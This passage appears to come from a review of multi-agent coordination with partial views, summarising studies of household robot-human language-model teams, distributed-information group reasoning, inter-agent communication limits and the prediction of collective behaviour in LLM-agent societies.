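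GPL depends on recognising each teammate. If a teammate passes behind a shelf and the learner treats it as new when it reappears, the learner has to start its record of that teammate again. Mean-field beliefs ignore identities, so they avoid this problem and may suit dense crowds of similar agents that are hard to tell apart.

Lost messages are a separate risk for methods that communicate while acting. DNA-MARL's random links affect only training, and MARO, which fills in missing observations with predictions, was tested in fixed teams. DGN could still compute an action if a message failed to arrive, because its attention weights would be shared among the remaining senders. But its agents trained with exactly three neighbours at every step, so a missing message would be unfamiliar to them, and Jiang and colleagues did not test this case.

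## How well do language-model agents coordinate with partial views?

The agents in the previous section learned by trial and error, most of them alongside the kind of teammate they later worked with. A language-model agent is a program that describes its situation to a general-purpose language model and carries out the action the model writes back. Developers usually did not train the model with its future teammates, so the team has had no chance to settle on conventions, and no centralised critic has corrected its mistakes.

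A language-model agent's history is a text that starts with the instructions and the task, and each step adds the latest observation, the model's reasoning and its action. The model has to work out what is hidden by rereading this text. *MACRO-LLM* (2026) points out that such agents have a limited view in space and also in time, because a model can read only a fixed amount of text at once and the oldest history may no longer fit.

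### A robot and a simulated human in one house

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested which information about a partner helps language-model agents with partial views. It used 1,000 household tasks from PARTNR, a benchmark set in simulated homes. A robot and a simulated human, both language-model agents, work together on jobs such as moving plates to the kitchen. Both know the rooms and furniture but have to find the objects. Only the human can clean, fill or pour things and switch appliances on and off. The agents cannot talk to each other.

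In PARTNR's usual setting with limited views, the robot also receives what the human perceives. Szlatincsán and colleagues removed this advantage, so each agent's record of the house came only from its own view. They then switched three aids on or off:

- **Seeing the partner.** While both agents are in the same room, each receives a short description of what the other is doing, such as "Picking apple_0". It also adds the objects the other can currently see to its own record.
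- **Exchanging object knowledge.** While both are in the same room, they merge their records of where objects are and what state they are in. The exchange is free of errors, but an agent cannot tell which facts came from its partner.
- **Predicting the partner.** The prompt asks the agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

Each of the four models was tested on all eight combinations, for a total of 32 runs of 1,000 tasks. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the larger one in compressed form), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. The table shows the runs without prediction. Each cell gives wasted effort, which is the share of actions spent on unnecessary rearrangements, followed by the number of simulator steps per task.

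| Model | Neither aid | Sees partner | Exchanges knowledge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 62.3%; 4,214 | 58.5%; 4,022 | 69.6%; 4,914 | 58.5%; 3,781 |
| Llama 70B | 39.4%; 3,056 | 36.5%; 3,425 | 43.0%; 3,041 | 36.5%; 3,095 |
| Gemini | 44.3%; 4,118 | 33.0%; 3,193 | 38.2%; 3,081 | 33.3%; 2,911 |
| DeepSeek | 38.2%; 3,857 | 28.1%; 3,112 | 34.8%; 2,951 | 27.5%; 2,794 |

Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for all four models. Exchanging knowledge cut the number of steps by 25 per cent for Gemini and 23 per cent for DeepSeek, and seeing the partner saved these two models almost as many. This weakens the conclusion of Szlatincsán and colleagues that seeing the partner mainly improves the quality of the work and exchanging knowledge mainly improves its speed. Neither aid changed the success rate of the three stronger models by more than 1.5 percentage points, which is within the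 uncertainty of a single run.

Llama 8B did worst when it exchanged knowledge with a partner it could not see, and its success rate fell from 60.9 to 54.3 per cent. This may be because objects turned up in new places with no sign that the partner had moved them. Szlatincsán and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they suggest labelling each shared fact with its source.

A task lasts until both partners finish, and the human usually finished last. An object often has to reach its destination before the human can clean or fill it, so the robot tended to finish first even though it completed more than half of the subtasks in every run. The two aids saved time mainly by reducing how long the human worked alone.

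### Why asking for a prediction lowered success

Asking agents to predict their partner lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Neither aid | Sees partner | Exchanges knowledge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −5.9 | −2.2 | +1.9 | −5.1 |
| Llama 70B | −3.1 | −3.7 | −4.8 | −4.7 |
| Gemini | −4.4 | −2.1 | −4.1 | −2.5 |
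| DeepSeek | −7.1 | −5.2 | −6.6 | −2.4 |

Some of these drops are small enough to be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain drops in 15 of 16 comparisons. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16, so the agents were not getting in each other's way more often. Szlatincsán and colleagues think that agents left jobs undone because they expected their partner to do them. The prediction prompt was also longer, and the model had to fit its prediction, reasoning and action into the same limit of 250 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have left less room for planning.

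The predictions were also poor, but only careful scoring shows this. The agents plan at different times, so one usually makes its prediction while the other is mid-action. Suppose the human is walking to a table and will then put down a cup. Under the lenient score, "go to the table" and "put the cup on the table" both count as correct. Under the strict score, only the second counts, because the robot can recognise the walk without anticipating anything.

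With both aids, Llama 70B named the right type of action about 56 per cent of the time under the lenient score, but at best 35 per cent under the strict one. The apparent benefit of seeing the partner was also half as large under the strict score. Even when the type was right under the lenient score, the agents named the wrong main object or place at least a third of the time on average.

At the junction, a predictor that was right 80 per cent of the time was not accurate enough for robot 1 to act on, and these agents were far less accurate. DeepSeek's loss in success shrank from 7.1 to 2.4 points as its robot's lenient accuracy rose from 28 to 49 per cent, which suggests that it did act on its predictions. LIAM and similar methods train on a partner's true actions, and some agents trained with varied partners learn to track them without being told to, but the language models here had only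 an instruction in their prompt.

When the two Llama models received the true position and state of every object at all times, tasks took 43 per cent fewer steps in the basic setting, but 94 per cent of the smaller model's wasted effort and 86 per cent of the larger model's remained. Most of the wasted effort therefore came from poor coordination rather than missing information about objects. Strict accuracy rose to at most 46 per cent, and asking for predictions still lowered success in all four comparisons, though by only 0.6 and 1.6 points for Llama 70B.

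These results come from single runs in a simulator with perfect perception, and both partners are language models. A real person might behave quite differently from the simulated one.

### When each model holds part of the facts

Other experiments let agents talk but divide the relevant facts among them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts a test that psychologists use with human groups. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out every destination except North Hill, but the facts that all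 four leaders share make another choice look better.

Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. Human groups also struggled on three of the tasks, where 38.5 per cent of people chose correctly after discussion, compared with 60.4 per cent of people who had all the facts.

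To find out where the agents went wrong, Li and colleagues changed how they communicated on 18 of the tasks:

| Communication | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and an objection to the leading option, then votes | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message lists everything it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

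The models could combine the facts once they had them, so they failed mostly by not sharing them in the discussion. The prompt probably contributed, because it asked for only one or two sentences at a time and did not mention that the others had different facts. However, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy on three tasks to only 46.7 per cent. *AsymPuzl* (2025) likewise reports that when two agents each had part of a puzzle, most did not share everything by default, although they could.

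Larger groups often did worse. For GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 35 points with three agents but by less than one point with seven. The decline was uneven, and groups of every size except four were tested on only five to seven tasks. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), each agent held part of the data for a computing task, and teams of more than 50 agents never solved the hardest tasks. Yang, Wang and colleagues also found, in *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, that success fell sharply as more agents joined a sorting task in which each saw only its own segment.

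### What agents send and what they can use

If agents exchange only their conclusions, they may lose information that no model can recover. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly believes that the chance of a match is 50 per cent, whichever type it has seen. The agents can find out whether the connectors match by telling each other the types, but not by exchanging these probabilities. In a fuller version with 60 cases, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the facts gave correct answers in all 60.

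Exchanging probabilities works when each agent's evidence is independent of the others' once the truth is known. With three separate sensors on one machine, Chu and Shen recovered the exact combined probability from the agents' reports. They had to correct for information that all the agents shared, because adding up the reports would count it several times. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) similarly warns that a group's shared memory should not treat the number of agents repeating a fact as evidence for it unless their sources are independent.

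In another task, Chu and Shen tested whether asking first helps. One agent had an error code and the other had a table of 16 or 64 entries. With a limit of 64 tokens for messages, two Qwen3.5 models answered all 100 questions correctly when the first agent sent its code, but only 74 when the second had to send as much of the table as would fit. Writing the table more compactly removed this difference. With 1,024 entries, the whole table arrived in compact form, but the larger Qwen model got three of 25 answers wrong. It made no mistakes when it had eight times as much room to reason. Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller model, left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 cases.

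*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used more practical tasks, built from contracts, financial filings, medical records and software. Across eight models, success fell by 22.9 percentage points when the necessary facts were split among team members instead of given to one model. It fell by a further 19.9 points when the members had to find those facts in longer documents. The first drop reflects both poor messages and errors by the team's coordinator, which chose whom to question and made the final decision.

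Irrelevant messages also hurt performance, as a longer sight range can. In 44 tax problems, some agents received documents that contained none of the necessary facts. The final decision-maker was right 21.2 per cent of the time when it read everyone's messages, and 68.9 per cent of the time when Park and colleagues deleted the messages from those agents and changed nothing else.

Structured notes can help agents keep track of a conversation. In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five agents private calendars and asked them to find a free 20-minute slot. Four models succeeded in 1 to 22.5 per cent of the 200 tasks with free conversation, and in 2 to 40 per cent with structured notes on available and rejected slots. Adding a fixed sequence of searching, proposing and voting raised the success rates to between 42 and 63.5 per cent.

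Training the agents as a team can also help. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that depended only on the final decision. On financial questions for teams of four, which were not in that set's training data, the average score rose from 25.5 to 40.8 per cent. In the one training run of three that they examined closely, every member spoke in 82.5 per cent of the tasks, up from 62.5 per cent, but the messages did not contain more of the necessary facts. In a separate experiment, the gains from training on contracts hardly carried over to merger agreements, where the score rose from 5.1 to 5.6 per cent.

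### Predicting one agent and predicting the group

An outside observer may also want to forecast what a large group of language-model agents will do. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) studied 9,455 recorded discussions in which 32 agents repeatedly agreed or disagreed with a statement over eight rounds. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 3n E4B or Llama 3.1 8B. Itkin fitted a simple statistical model that predicts each agent's next opinion from its current and first opinions, the round and the group average, then added the opinions of the agent's neighbours in the network.

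Knowing the neighbours' opinions improved individual predictions in all 16 settings. To forecast the group, the statistical model used only the first round of opinions and generated the rest itself, so its errors could affect later predictions. On new questions, neighbour information reduced the error in the group's average opinion by 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the networks were also new, the reduction was 0.024, but the interval (−0.006 to 0.056) includes zero. The reduction became clearer when Itkin added information about the questions and the agents' assigned characters, so neighbour information may also help slightly on new networks.

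A model can predict individual agents better than another model but forecast the group worse, because errors in the same direction add up while opposite errors cancel. Suppose every agent has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing. A model that predicts 55 per cent for everyone is nearly right about each agent, but its group average is 5 percentage points too high. A model that predicts 70 per cent for half of the agents and 30 per cent for the rest is much less accurate about individuals, but gets the group average right.

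Itkin found that, for Llama on opinion questions with new networks, neighbour information improved individual predictions but increased the error in the group average from 0.42 to 0.53. A model that ignored all interaction had an error of only 0.17.

Group behaviour can still be predictable. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, repeatedly asked the model mistral:7b whether it would share a political post, given how many of the accounts it followed had done so. It agreed at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of 10 had shared the post, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. From these rates, Baumann and Starnini closely predicted how far posts spread among 1,000 agents. Predictions based only on the fraction of contacts sharing the post, and not the number, were inaccurate. The task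 made prediction easier because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two counts.

In both studies, the predictor is outside the group. Itkin's model has access to every agent's opinion and the whole network, so its results do not show how well an agent inside the group could predict its neighbours from a partial view.

### Would stronger models do better?

The exact success rates in these experiments are probably out of date because stronger models are now available. The household study used small or older models. Li and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but nothing newer. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.5 in some of their experiments.

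The gap between a team and a single well-informed model may not close simply because models improve. Among Li and colleagues' models, neither size nor skill at solving the tasks alone reliably predicted how well a group did. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1 per cent after discussion, while versions of GPT-5 did no better than the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini. In the household tasks, DeepSeek had the highest success rate but lost the most when asked to predict its partner. More capable models may ask better questions and make better use of long messages, as the Qwen model did with more room to reason. But they cannot recover facts that a teammate's message leaves out, so two agents that exchange only their 50 per cent estimates about the connector will remain at 50 per cent.
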